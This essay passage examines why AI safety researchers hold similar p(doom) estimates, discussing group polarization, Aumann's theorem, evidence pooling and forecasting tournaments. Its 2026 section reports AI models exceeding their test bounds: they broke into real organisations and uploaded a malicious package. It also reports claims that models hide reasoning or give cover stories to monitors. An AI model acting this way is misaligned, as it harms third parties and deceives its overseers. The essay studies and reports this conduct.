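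People also find the number hard to choose. Experiments on choice dilemmas suggest that people rely on others more when they are unsure how to use a scale. In 1976 Peter Reingen showed people two answers to a dilemma, one requiring a 1 in 10 chance of success and the other 7 in 10, and asked which person was taking the greater risk. Thirty percent got it wrong. Franklin Boster and Hale later told participants how a majority had supposedly answered. The invented majority swayed people who used this confusing scale, while the content of the dilemma mattered more to people who used a clearer one.

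Hale found the same pattern in an experiment with 294 students. In a second experiment, which included a real discussion, groups became more extreme only if they had the clearer scale. So confusion seems to make people follow others' numbers, but it doesn't necessarily make a group more extreme.

P(doom) is a confusing scale because its definition and time limit vary. A newcomer who has no idea whether to say 3% or 30% will probably look at what respected people say. This could explain much of the change in individuals' estimates among people who arrived without a real one, but it would explain less about veterans, who settled on a number long ago.

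A norm can also outlive the people who started it. Forsyth (2000), in *Social Comparison and Influence in Groups*, describes follow-ups to Sherif's experiment with the point of light. Researchers planted someone who exaggerated how far the light moved, and the group's estimates rose. The researchers then replaced the plant and, gradually, everyone else. The inflated estimates usually lasted until the membership had changed five or six times. However, people watching the light never got new information about it, whereas AI researchers get new evidence every month. A norm that began with a few influential pessimists should fade faster if the evidence contradicts it.

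### Which estimates earn respect

Social comparison raises a group's average p(doom) only if members admire high estimates, which they might. Somebody who expects AGI soon can seem better informed than somebody who expects it in 30 years, and their work seems more urgent. The critic on the Effective Altruism Forum who described a loop of selection and influence claimed that people with a strong sense of urgency also become senior.

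But members of AI safety forums also value calibration, which means giving probabilities that match how often the predicted events happen. A person who announces that AGI will arrive within two years risks being visibly wrong in two years. If members mainly respect careful forecasting, a newcomer has a reason to avoid extreme numbers.

Newcomb's study of the liberal women's college shows how to investigate this. In the 1936 presidential election, 62% of first-year students preferred the Republican candidate, compared with 15% of juniors and seniors. Newcomb also found that the more popular students tended to be more liberal, so it was clear that the college rewarded liberal views. Researchers could ask members of the AI safety community whom they respect, then check whether those people give higher estimates of AI risk than other members.

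Leaders' answers to the February 2026 poll varied so much that a newcomer who wanted to impress them would have trouble knowing which number to give. This suggests that strong pressure towards a single number across the whole community is unlikely, but it doesn't rule out pressure within individual organisations, where the leaders may agree more.

### Testimony about pressure

People complain of pressure to be more pessimistic about AI risk and of pressure to be less pessimistic. *When the Alarm Bell Is Silenced*, a 2025 post published under the name funnyfranco, claims that the community accepts that alignment is hard, that timelines are short and that humanity might not survive, but not that extinction is inevitable. According to the post, anyone who says extinction is inevitable loses support and becomes "a defeatist, a crank, a demotivator". It also claims that many safety researchers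 privately suspect that humanity is doomed, and keep up a hopeful front because their funding and careers depend on it.

The post is weak testimony because its author, by their own account, is outside the community and has no funding or position to lose, and so can only guess at the pressure on people who do. Its low score fits the claim that readers punish such views, but the post also dismisses demands for empirical evidence, which gave readers another reason to dislike it. Very bleak writing can do well in the same circles. Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* is one of the best-known posts about AI risk, and Yampolskiy publicly puts the probability of doom at 99.9%.

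The complaint is more plausible as an objection to saying that nothing can be done. A person who puts the chance of extinction at 95% can still argue that the remaining 5% is worth fighting for, while someone who calls extinction certain is telling colleagues that their work is pointless. If people do hold back for this reason, public estimates understate how worried some members are, whereas critics of the community usually suspect that they overstate it.

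The commenter on Sempere's post who noticed that hardly anyone gives an estimate of 0.1% attributed this to habits of speech, but social pressure could produce the same gap. *The Influence of Group Psychology on Network Cluster Behavior* describes a "spiral of silence", in which people who think they are in the minority speak cautiously or not at all, which makes the majority look even larger. A few members who put the risk at 1% could each conclude from the others' silence that no one else shares their view.

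Others deny that such pressure exists. The former MIRI communications worker who argued with Sempere said the institute's incentives didn't favour pessimism, and an organiser of the leaders' summit defended its poll by pointing to the range of answers. Garfinkel stayed in the field despite giving a very low estimate, and LessWrong publishes long attacks on the case for doom. These examples show people can disagree openly, though established researchers and outsiders risk less by doing so than a junior employee whose contract is up for renewal.

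People's sincere denials that a group influenced them are also weaker evidence than they seem. Forsyth reports that most of the people in Sherif's experiment said they had made up their minds before the others spoke and that the others hadn't influenced them, even though their answers converged. Members of the AI safety community and their critics may be similarly mistaken when they report that they formed their views independently.

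### Private belief and public statement

People who give in to group pressure may change what they say without changing what they believe. In an experiment by Abrams and colleagues, members of a person's own group had less influence when that person answered in private. But the Finnish and American groups that discussed politics shifted in their private ratings, so discussion can also change what people believe. Almost every well-known p(doom) in AI safety is a public statement, so it may differ from what the person privately believes.

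*Social Sampling and Expressed Attitudes* simulates people who compromise between their private attitudes and what those around them say. At first, their stated views converge. Then people move to neighbourhoods where others share their private views, so they no longer need to tone down their own. Stated views end up more polarized than they would have been if people cared less about their neighbours' opinions.

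For example, suppose a researcher privately puts p(doom) at 25% and always states a number halfway between that and the local norm. In a university department where the norm is 5%, she says 15%. She then joins a safety team where the norm is 35% and says 30%. Her private estimate is still 25%, which she understated before and now slightly overstates. But anyone comparing her two statements would conclude that her estimate had doubled, and might blame her new colleagues for making her more worried.

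Asking the same people for both a signed and an anonymous estimate would reveal part of the gap between what they say and what they believe. If the anonymous estimates are more spread out in both directions, members are holding back both low and high estimates in public. If they are mostly lower, group pressure is inflating the public estimates. Identical answers would be good evidence that people say what they believe, but not that they came to believe it independently. A researcher who has said 30% in public for several years may have come to believe it, particularly if her colleagues keep repeating her reasons to her.

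## The case that members converge on shared evidence

In 1970, almost all lung cancer researchers were convinced that smoking causes the disease. They read the same journals and knew what their senior colleagues thought, and few people who considered cigarettes harmless had chosen that career. Selection and social influence could have contributed to their agreement, but they agreed mainly because the evidence consistently supported that conclusion.

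According to the shared-evidence explanation, members of the AI safety community hold similar beliefs about AI risk because they have seen the same evidence. They have spent far more time on the question than most AI researchers have. They have read about experiments in which models cheat on tests or mislead their users, and some work with models that nobody outside their company has seen. On this view, members' careers and friendships matter mainly because they determine who sees the evidence.

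In the lung cancer example, doctors in other specialities who read the studies came to agree with the researchers. Researchers who publish on AI understand AI systems at least as well as the safety community's funders and policy staff do, so general expertise can't explain why their beliefs differ. For shared evidence to explain the community's agreement, its members must have particular evidence that other AI researchers lack or haven't looked at.

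### What Aumann's theorem says

The best-known formal reason to expect agreement is a theorem from the mathematician Robert Aumann's *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976). A person's prior is the set of probabilities they start from, and their posteriors are the probabilities they reach after seeing their evidence. Aumann proved that if two people have the same prior, and their posteriors for an event are common knowledge, then those posteriors are equal. Common knowledge means that both people know something, each knows that the other knows it, each knows that the other knows that, and so on without end. The theorem holds even if the two have seen completely different evidence.

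The proof starts from all the situations that are still possible given what is common knowledge. In each of them, the first person's evidence must lead to the same estimate, say 30%, or the estimate wouldn't be common knowledge. The event's probability across all these situations is therefore 30%. The same reasoning applies to the second person's estimate. Since both people start from the same prior, they are calculating the same probability, so their estimates must be equal.

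Two people can know each other's estimates and still disagree, as a version of Aumann's own example shows. A prize is equally likely to be behind any of four doors, and Ann and Bob estimate the chance that it is behind door 1 or door 4. Ann learns only whether it is behind the first two doors or the last two. Bob learns only whether it is behind door 4. The prize is behind door 1, so Ann says 50% and Bob says 33%. Each could have worked out the other's estimate in advance, so hearing it doesn't change their own.

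They agree once they talk. When Bob announces 33%, both know that the prize isn't behind door 4. If Ann had learned that it was behind one of the last two doors, she would now drop to 0%. She stays at 50%, so Bob learns that it is behind door 1 or 2 and moves to 50% as well.

Ann and Bob exchange only numbers, but those numbers reflect their evidence. Econlib (2015) quotes the economists Tyler Cowen and Robin Hanson, who call another person's opinion "a powerful summary of everything that person knows". A newcomer to AI safety who raises her p(doom) after hearing only her colleagues' numbers may therefore be using their evidence indirectly, although to an observer this looks the same as social comparison.

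A single number is a poor summary if nobody knows how much evidence it is based on. Aumann imagines two people who know nothing about how biased a coin is. One tosses it once and gets heads, so she should estimate a two-thirds chance of heads on the next toss. Someone who gets three heads in four tosses should give the same estimate. Likewise, a 30% p(doom) reached after ten years of research looks the same as one reached in an afternoon. Under the theorem, honest people would resolve this through further exchanges until their estimates matched, but members of the AI safety community seldom go through many rounds.

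In *Public Disagreement*, Sethi and Yildiz (2012) examined people who start from different priors and can't see each other's. If those priors are independent, some private information stays hidden, and in large groups communication breaks down entirely. Listeners can't tell whether a colleague's high estimate of risk reflects strong evidence or a pessimistic prior.

The theorem is also a problem for the shared-evidence explanation. The community's leaders gave answers from 5% to 95% in February 2026, but people with a common prior should be closer to agreement after years of discussion. If safety researchers and other AI researchers, whose estimates are lower, had the same prior and respected each other's judgment, each group's estimates should also move toward the other's. Aumann noted that people who respect each other do disagree strongly about probabilities, and that this might count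 against the assumption of common priors. But they may instead disagree because they suspect each other of systematic bias, as many people on both sides of the AI risk debate do.

### Pooling and double counting

People who share evidence and reason correctly from it can look exactly like a polarizing group, because discussion can move them all much further in the direction they already leaned. Suppose five people start at 50% and each reaches 60% on evidence independent of the others'. Odds of 60 to 40 are 1.5 to 1, so each person's evidence multiplied the odds by 1.5. When they pool their evidence, the odds become 1.5 to the fifth power, or about 7.6 to 1, which is a probability of 88%.

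If they had all got to 60% by reading the same essay, the right answer after the discussion would still be 60%. Moving to 88% would count the essay five times. The right answer depends on how many separate pieces of evidence the five have between them:

| Separate pieces of evidence | Starting from 50% | Starting from 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 7% |
| 2 | 69% | 11% |
| 3 | 77% | 15% |
| 4 | 84% | 21% |
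| 5 | 88% | 29% |

The last column starts from the median among AI authors. Five people who each had modest evidence of their own could reasonably move from 7% to 29% by pooling it. That is above the leaders' median of 25%, so pooling could explain the whole gap between the two medians if the evidence is real and independent.

Pooling also gives a better answer to which way a group at 25% leans, because the answer depends on what its members believed before they saw any evidence. If five people started at 5% and each reached 25% independently, they should end at 99.8% after pooling their evidence. If they started at 50%, they should end at 0.4%. Results this extreme suggest that the estimates of real people who read the same websites are nowhere near independent.

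Double counting gets worse when people pool estimates that already include one another's evidence. If a sixth person starts from 50%, hears that each of the five is now at 88%, and treats their estimates as independent, she will arrive at 99.996%. To avoid this error, she needs to know that the five have already talked to one another.

Glaeser and Sunstein (2007) think people often fail to make this correction. They accept that group polarization can result from rational updating but find that implausible in many settings. They think people are better described as "Credulous Bayesians", who give too much weight to what others say when the speakers share sources or belong to a highly unrepresentative group.

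An unrepresentative group can mislead a newcomer even if its members haven't copied each other's beliefs, because she doesn't meet the people who looked into AI risk and were reassured.

### Can rational people expect to become more extreme?

In *Group Polarization in a Model of Information Aggregation*, Roux and Sobel (2015) model rational people who all want the same thing, in groups that have better information than any one member. They give conditions under which the groups' decisions vary more than the individuals' would. Aumann's coin shows why this can happen. Someone who has seen one toss will estimate either 33% or 67%, while the estimate of a group that has seen four can range from 17% to 83%. People with weak evidence should stay close to their starting estimates, and pooling evidence gives a group reason to move further.

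More evidence can move a group away from the view its members lean towards. *Information Aggregation and Group Decisions* (Sobel, 2006) shows that, without some restriction on the kind of information members have, their individual recommendations don't constrain what the group should decide. For example, suppose an AI system is dangerous only if it has exactly one of two flaws, because with both it crashes at once. Each flaw is independently 40% likely. One engineer finds the first flaw and puts the danger at 60%, the chance that the second is absent. Another finds the second flaw and also says 60%. When they compare notes, they learn that the system has both flaws and is therefore harmless.

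In these models, a group can become more extreme, but no member can expect her own belief to do so. For example, a member at 60% who is about to hear from a colleague with one more piece of evidence of the same strength should see a 52% chance that it will raise her to 69% and a 48% chance that it will return her to 50%. Weighted by their chances, these outcomes average 60%, her current estimate. If she expected to end up higher on average, she should raise her estimate now.

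*Polarization is not (standard) Bayesian* argues that standard models can't explain the core of real polarization, because people who enter a like-minded discussion can predict which way it will move them. Sempere's remark that people who move to the Bay Area often become more worried about AI raises the same problem. Someone who puts the risk at 20%, is about to move there, and expects to be at 40% within a year should say 40% now if she trusts the process that will change her mind, or discount the change when it comes if she doesn't.

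In *Rational Polarization*, the philosopher Kevin Dorst accepts that people polarize predictably but denies that this makes them irrational. Assuming that rational people can expect evidence to be useful to them, he proves that predictable polarization can be rational if and only if the evidence is ambiguous, meaning that the rational response to it isn't obvious.

In a newspaper version of the argument, Dorst describes comforting a friend after a job interview. He reminds the friend how excited the interviewers were, which is clear evidence of success. When the friend worries that one of them looked unhappy, Dorst says the man is always grumpy, which makes the bad sign ambiguous. The friend will probably leave more confident, even if everything Dorst said is true.

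Something similar could happen in AI safety. A worried researcher who reads a reassuring paper looks hard for a flaw. If she finds one, she has a clear reason to dismiss the paper. If she doesn't, she can't tell whether the paper is sound or she missed something, so it reassures her only a little. Over time she becomes more worried, while a sceptic who checks alarming papers just as carefully becomes less worried.

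*Contra Kevin Dorst's Rational Polarization*, a reply on LessWrong, defends the standard rule that people can't rationally predict which way their own beliefs will change. In the rule's favour, a researcher who knows how often she catches real flaws can calculate how much a failed search for them should reassure her, and her beliefs then no longer drift predictably. Dorst's defence works best for people who don't know how often they catch real flaws, which is probably most people. But he concedes in an essay for Phenomenal World that he can't show people's actual habits are rational, only that they could be.

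### What insiders saw in 2026

For most of the community's history, its shared evidence was mainly arguments and small experiments, which anyone could read. In 2026, much of the important evidence came from inside AI companies.

On July 30, Anthropic disclosed that its AI, Claude, had broken into the systems of three real organisations during cybersecurity tests. Claude had been told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it connected. Anthropic called the incidents closer to operational failures and said that Claude appeared to believe its targets were simulated.

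In September, Anthropic withdrew that explanation. It had found a fourth incident, and a search of about 481 million transcripts turned up no others as severe. In the most worrying case, a model called Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library and used a password leaked by one of the 15 systems that installed it. When researchers reran the model from midway points in the transcript and made it clearer that the internet was real, its behaviour barely changed. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Other copies of the model that saw the same outputs without the preceding context were much more likely to recognise a real system.

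The company concluded that its models had been reckless and had interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on. It called this misalignment, meaning behaviour that departed from what the developers wanted. But it also reported that the models had never strayed from the exercise they were given, coordinated with other agents or tried to hide what they did. In a simulated replication, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models. The company didn't consider the behaviour a new kind of misalignment, but said the incidents had changed its view of how severe the consequences could be.

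The UK AI Security Institute saw similar behaviour in separate tests. In nine of its 43 runs, Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). This confirms that the first result wasn't a fluke of one company's tests. It is weaker evidence about AI in general, because both results involved the same model, which behaved worse than others.

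Outside reviewers with some access to private evidence reached mixed conclusions. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that its models are very unlikely to have severe and pervasive unnoticed misalignment. METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, reviewed that part of the report in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) thought the company was probably right to call the risk of catastrophe low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause one. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Seeing examples left out of the public version also led them to think the company's monitoring was weaker than it looked from outside.

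On that point, people who saw more evidence became more worried, as the shared-evidence explanation predicts. But more evidence can also reassure people. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier report's section on automated research and agreed with its conclusion because of evidence the section didn't include. It would probably have disagreed if it had seen only the evidence in that section.

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cites more than two dozen sources who say that many employees no longer believe the strongest internal models can be safely released. Researchers told Mills that the most advanced models sometimes hide their reasoning or give a cover story to satisfy human monitors. Some insiders think the problem is fixable, while others think the companies should stop training new models altogether.

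That split fits a weaker version of the shared-evidence explanation, in which evidence makes low estimates hard to defend but is compatible with a wide range of higher ones. It is hard to reconcile with the stronger claim that seeing the evidence leads to a single conclusion. The February poll of leaders showed much the same pattern.

### Did the evidence move insiders and outsiders alike?

Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that the incidents, together with apparently faster AI progress, convinced a number of researchers and industry leaders that the risk of losing control of AI was urgent enough that development should slow soon. Anthropic's official assessment changed less, with its rating of the risk from misalignment rising from "very low" to "low", according to a blog post on *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

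Some outsiders who knew about the incidents reacted differently. Ross McKerchar, in *When AI doesn't know the target is real*, published by the security company Sophos, had described an earlier break-in by an OpenAI test agent as more a story about containment than about an attacker. After Claude's incidents, he wrote that the lessons were the same. In Constellation Research's *Anthropic said Claude hacked three companies*, one analyst joked that Anthropic was boasting of more break-ins than OpenAI.

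Those who were unconcerned were responding to the July account, which blamed the misconfiguration and which the company later judged too generous to its model, so it would be unfair to say they saw the evidence and dismissed it. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that members of Congress received a letter with the same interpretation, which the company later walked back. A proper comparison would show both groups the September findings.

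Other outsiders seem to be moving in the same direction as insiders, judging by the support for a slowdown in the survey of AI researchers that Sandle reported. That fits the shared-evidence explanation, but no one seems to have asked the same insiders and outsiders for their p(doom) both before and after the incidents.

A study of how AI incidents change people's beliefs could mistake equal responses to the same evidence for polarization if it measured the changes in percentage points. Suppose everyone agrees that the incidents are twice as likely in a world heading for catastrophe as in one that isn't. Someone outside the AI safety community who puts the probability of catastrophe at 5% should then move to 9.5%, and a member who puts it at 25% should move to 40%. The member has moved about three times as far in percentage points, and the gap between them has grown from 20 points to about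 30, even though the odds have doubled for both.

The incidents also came too late to explain most of the agreement, since the people surveyed in 2021 who worked on long-term AI questions were already worried. Defenders of the shared-evidence explanation can reply, with some merit, that the earlier arguments were good evidence, and that models doing harm in pursuit of a task is what we should expect if those arguments are right. But these models were carrying out cyberattacks because the test required it, and many people who never worried about extinction would have expected trouble from connecting them to the internet.

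### Filtered evidence and repeated sources

Companies filter their evidence before outsiders see it, much as forums filter arguments. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's stated reason was that the information could help other developers go faster. Outsiders could read METR's conclusions but check only part of the evidence behind them.

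This filter could bias beliefs about risk in either direction. A company has commercial reasons to hide bad news, so the public may see too little evidence of danger. But investigators who search millions of transcripts for attacks will report the ones they find, and people tend to remember four incidents better than how many transcripts were searched. Members who mainly hear about the incidents at work could end up too worried, while members of the public who mainly hear company statements could underestimate the danger.

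Even people who can see the redacted evidence may interpret it to fit what they already think, because it can be ambiguous. METR writes that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were both quite uncertain. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk from the July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

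Cotra, who worked on METR's investigation of the OpenAI incident, complains of a "massive information asymmetry" between companies and outside scientists. She wants evaluators to publish as much of their evidence as possible, so readers can form their own views instead of trusting the evaluators' judgment. Publishing more evidence would make the shared-evidence explanation easier to test, since researchers could give the same material to people who have no stake in it.

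A more serious problem arises when members treat several reports of the same evidence as independent. More than two dozen people spoke to Axios, but they may have been describing the same few test results at two companies. If 24 independent accounts each multiplied the odds of catastrophe by 1.5, the combined multiplier would be almost 17,000. If all 24 accounts described the same two test results, and each result multiplied the odds by 1.5, the correct multiplier would be 2.25.

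Reviews by other organisations don't fully solve this. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not. As evidence, he quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. People who are friends or share a building may reach similar judgments for reasons other than the evidence.

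However, METR's reviews were more critical than the company's own reports, so METR's staff weren't just repeating what their friends told them. Together, a METR review and a company report provide more evidence than one source would, but less than two independent sources would.

### Sceptics who have seen the evidence

If the evidence is as strong as worried members think, well-informed sceptics should be rare. Some exist, such as Garfinkel, and well-informed participants in a forecasting tournament also did not converge.

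Different starting estimates could explain why reasonable people who have the same evidence and interpret it the same way still disagree about AI risk. Suppose two people start by putting the probability of an AI catastrophe at 1% and 20%, and agree that everything they have read multiplies the odds by five. The first ends up at about 5% and the second at about 56%, so they still disagree about whether humanity is in serious danger.

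But this reply weakens the shared-evidence explanation. If the evidence multiplies the odds by only five, people who start at 1% should stay near the bottom of the range even after years in the field, and the community should contain many of them. To bring them to 50%, the evidence would have to multiply their odds by 99, and evidence that strong should also have moved the sceptics who studied it. Weaker evidence could still explain much of the community's worry, but then the shortage of low estimates would have to come partly from who joins or who speaks up.

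## Experiments that expose people to AI risk arguments

If arguments made members of the AI safety community worried, the same arguments should worry other people who hear them. Researchers have tested this on AI experts, skilled forecasters and the audience of a public lecture, with exposure ranging from a few minutes of reading to months of debate. People new to the subject changed their views more than people with settled views, who hardly changed theirs, though the evidence about newcomers is weaker.

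### A short text for AI experts

As an experiment within his survey of AI experts, Field randomly assigned each participant one of four texts that took under five minutes to read. In the first, Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher, summarised the worry that AI systems will end up with the wrong goals. The second was from Bill Joy's *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, an influential warning mostly about other technologies. The third, an excerpt from Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, was a vivid story about the near future. The fourth, included for comparison, was a WIRED article about blocking malicious uses of AI that didn't mention AGI or extinction.

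Participants rated the same nine statements about AI before and after reading. Afterwards they agreed slightly less that catastrophic risks are overstated, and slightly more that technical researchers should be concerned about them. These changes were too small to distinguish from chance. Aschenbrenner's dramatic scenario had much the same effect as the news article. Field didn't survey participants again later, so we don't know whether any effect faded or grew as they thought it over.

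The experiment could only have detected a large effect. Of the 111 participants, 87 got past the reading, or about 22 for each text. Their first ratings of the statement that catastrophic risks are overstated had a standard deviation of 1.19 points. If each person's two ratings correlated at 0.8, a reasonable guess for answers given minutes apart, a warning needed to shift ratings about 0.6 points further than the WIRED article did for an 80% chance of a statistically significant result. Pooling the three warnings and comparing them with the article would lower that threshold only to about 0.5.

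On the same assumption, Field's experiment would have failed to detect a shift of 0.3 points about three times in four. Such a shift would be more than a sixth of the 1.7-point gap between safety researchers and academics on this statement, which is a large effect for five minutes' reading. So the experiment makes it unlikely that one short text gives a typical AI expert the views of a typical safety researcher, but a series of such texts might still have a considerable effect.

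Field suggests that the experts barely changed their views because their beliefs about AI form a coherent worldview, and perhaps because they felt defensive. But some gave reasons. One complained that the reading naively extended a trend, and that the same logic would predict that computer chips will eventually have transistors smaller than the Planck length, which is far smaller than an atom.

The texts may also have been the wrong kind. In March 2022 the researcher Vael Gates interviewed around 100 AI experts, presented the standard arguments that AI poses an existential risk and asked what they thought. Gates found that machine-learning researchers prefer technical material by other machine-learning researchers to anything philosophical. Field took his nine statements from objections raised in 42 of these interviews, but only one of his three warnings, Russell's, came close to what Gates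 recommends. Readers rated it the most favourably. The interviews had no comparison group, so they are better evidence of which objections experts raise than of how much the arguments changed their views.

### Four months of argument for prizes

The Forecasting Research Institute ran a much longer test, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, between June and October 2022. Some of the 169 participants were experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics or other dangers. The rest were superforecasters, people who had done exceptionally well at predicting events such as foreign elections a year or two ahead.

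The experts overlapped only partly with the AI safety community. About 42% of them had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, according to a comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*.

Participants first made forecasts alone. They then joined teams made up only of experts or only of superforecasters, which the organisers later merged into mixed teams. Finally, each team saw the other teams' forecasts. Teammates voted on who had written the most useful comments and explanations, and the winners received cash. Participants wrote more than five million words in total.

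80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, an interview with one of the organisers, gives both groups' estimates of the probability of extinction caused by AI before 2100. The AI experts started at 6% and ended at 3%, while the superforecasters went from 0.5% to 0.38%. The gap roughly halved in percentage points, but the experts' final estimate was still about eight times the superforecasters', down from twelve times. The superforecasters' small change was away from the experts' estimate.

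Karger puts little weight on the convergence. It is statistically significant only if we treat the forecasts as independent, and that assumption is doubtful because the forecasters had spent months talking to each other. News that AI safety was getting more attention may also have reassured the experts.

About half of the experts also dropped out (51%, compared with 19% of superforecasters). Unless the two expert medians cover the same people, part of the fall from 6% to 3% could be due to selection. If the most worried experts were more likely to drop out, the median would have fallen without anyone changing their mind.

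Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, conclude that neither side materially changed the other's views. They find this puzzling if participants were carefully weighing faint clues about the distant future, but less so if participants were looking for evidence that confirmed their views, knowing that nobody would soon prove them wrong. In support of the second explanation, they report that the people most worried about AI made unusually extreme forecasts for the long term but not for the short term.

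That pattern also has an innocent explanation. People who expect AI progress to accelerate for decades and people who expect it to level off can agree about the next two years, because the two curves look much the same at the start. Karger makes a similar point in the interview.

The most worried participants also overestimated other people's long-term estimates of AI risk. If members of the AI safety community make the same mistake about each other, anyone trying to match the norm will aim too high. Social comparison could easily raise estimates this way, but the tournament can't show that it did, because worried people may simply assume that others think as they do.

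Several participants blamed the format. One said that teammates were mostly anonymous usernames and that feedback often took more than a week, by which time they had forgotten the details. Another said they had often changed their mind in conversation but wasn't sure they ever had in a comment thread. If that is common, the long debates on AI safety forums may persuade fewer people than their length suggests. A third participant wondered whether strong team identities had made people stubborn, as self-categorization theory would predict.

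### How the early forecasts turned out

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's shorter-term questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate overall. Both groups underestimated AI progress, and the superforecasters were further off.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to the scores language models went on to achieve on three tests:

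| Test | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |

The experts gave each result 2 to 3.5 times the probability that the superforecasters did. If the three results were independent, someone who had trusted both groups equally should now favour the experts' picture of AI progress by about 17 to 1. But all three tests measure the progress of the same kind of model, so about 3 to 1 is more reasonable.

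This modestly favours the more worried group. Even the experts underestimated what AI could soon do, so it is harder to argue that their worry came from overestimating it.

Test scores from 2025 do much less to show who is right about extinction, because they can't settle what effects very capable AI would have. Both groups already expected such AI this century, the experts by 2046 and the superforecasters by 2060. They disagreed more about its effects. For example, AI experts gave a 25% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2100, and superforecasters gave 2% to 3%.

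### Eight weeks with the other side

Some readers of the tournament's results suspected that the two sides had never properly engaged with each other. The blogger Scott Alexander thought that many participants had barely encountered the arguments about AI extinction before, and that a couple of months of discussion alongside a dozen other questions wasn't enough to absorb them. Peter McCluskey, one of the worried participants, had spent so much time on LessWrong that he found it easy to forget that some smart people considered recent AI advances mostly hype, and he had no argument prepared for them.

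Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues quote both comments in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* and describe a follow-up designed partly to answer such criticisms. In April and May 2023, 11 people who were concerned about AI debated 11 sceptics. The concerned group were AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew the subject. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, and all 11 had put the risk of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament.

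The sceptics read a series of essays on why this could be the most important century in history, and most attended question-and-answer sessions with AI risk experts, including one from DeepMind. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other side, in which both had to summarise the other's view. The typical sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the typical concerned participant spent 31.

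Participants estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The sceptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%.

Even these changes were partly due to outside events. Six of the concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them, but three of the six attributed this to how policymakers and the public were responding to AI risk. GPT-4 had just come out, and one participant went from 60% to 30% partly because leading figures in AI had begun to issue public warnings. The sceptics showed no clear movement in either direction. Five raised their estimates, four lowered them and another corrected a typing error, and the group's mean fell slightly while its median rose.

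Misunderstanding doesn't explain why the two camps didn't converge. When participants listed the best arguments on each side at the end, their summaries of their opponents' case mostly matched what the opponents had written. This is hard to reconcile with persuasive-arguments theory, which predicts that the camps would converge, as the students in the depolarization experiments did.

The theory can still hold if the sceptics heard the arguments but found them weak. They distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps and started from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned group thought more about what has happened to other animals, such as the large mammals that died out on most continents after humans arrived. These starting points are not really arguments about AI, so a new argument about AI may do little to change them.

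The sceptics did say that demonstrations would change their estimates. One question was whether METR or a similar group would find by 2030 that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The sceptics thought there was about a 1% chance of this, but if it happened, they expected to raise their estimate of the probability of catastrophe from about 0.1% to 1%. If shared evidence explains the AI safety community's similar beliefs, outsiders should respond to evidence in this way too.

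But the participants didn't expect any single finding to bring their estimates close together. For a typical pair of opponents, they expected the answer to the METR question to narrow the gap from 22.7 to 21.5 percentage points on average. They made these predictions in 2023 and may be wrong about how they would react. Asking the same 22 people again after the AI break-ins of 2026 would show whether the sceptics respond to real incidents as they said they would.

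For both groups, one of the most informative questions was whether their own peers would change their minds by 2030. Rosenberg and colleagues think the most likely reason is that a change of mind among people the participants trust would signal surprising new information. They acknowledge that wanting to agree with friends would produce the same answer. Either way, participants expected to learn more from their own side's reactions than from most developments in AI. If members of the AI safety community respond the same way, a few respected people who change their minds could shift many others.

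The choice of participants made a large shift unlikely. The sceptics' group excluded anyone whom the tournament had persuaded to raise their estimate above 1%, so its members had already resisted months of argument. Scholars who collaborate on a study with their academic opponents do sometimes change their beliefs. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* surveyed scholars who had done this and found that about 34% reported some change in beliefs, 24% reported none, and 41% said it was complicated.

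The two groups were also closer on the risk of a wider set of disasters over the next thousand years, including AI halving the human population or making life miserable. The concerned group put the probability at 40% and the sceptics at 30%. The concerned group expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the sceptics by 2450. Much of their apparent disagreement about whether AI is dangerous is therefore about when it will be. An experiment that measures only p(doom) by 2100 could miss people becoming more worried about later centuries.

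### An audience of newcomers and enthusiasts

Most people who consider joining the AI safety community are less settled in their views than superforecasters who have already debated AI risk for months. The best evidence on less committed people comes from a public event at Harvard in March 2026 about the book by Yudkowsky and Soares. Soares, MIRI's president, spoke for 13 minutes. He then talked for 35 minutes with a host, the Harvard physics educator Greg Kestin, who raised counterarguments. Finally, Soares took questions for 13 minutes.

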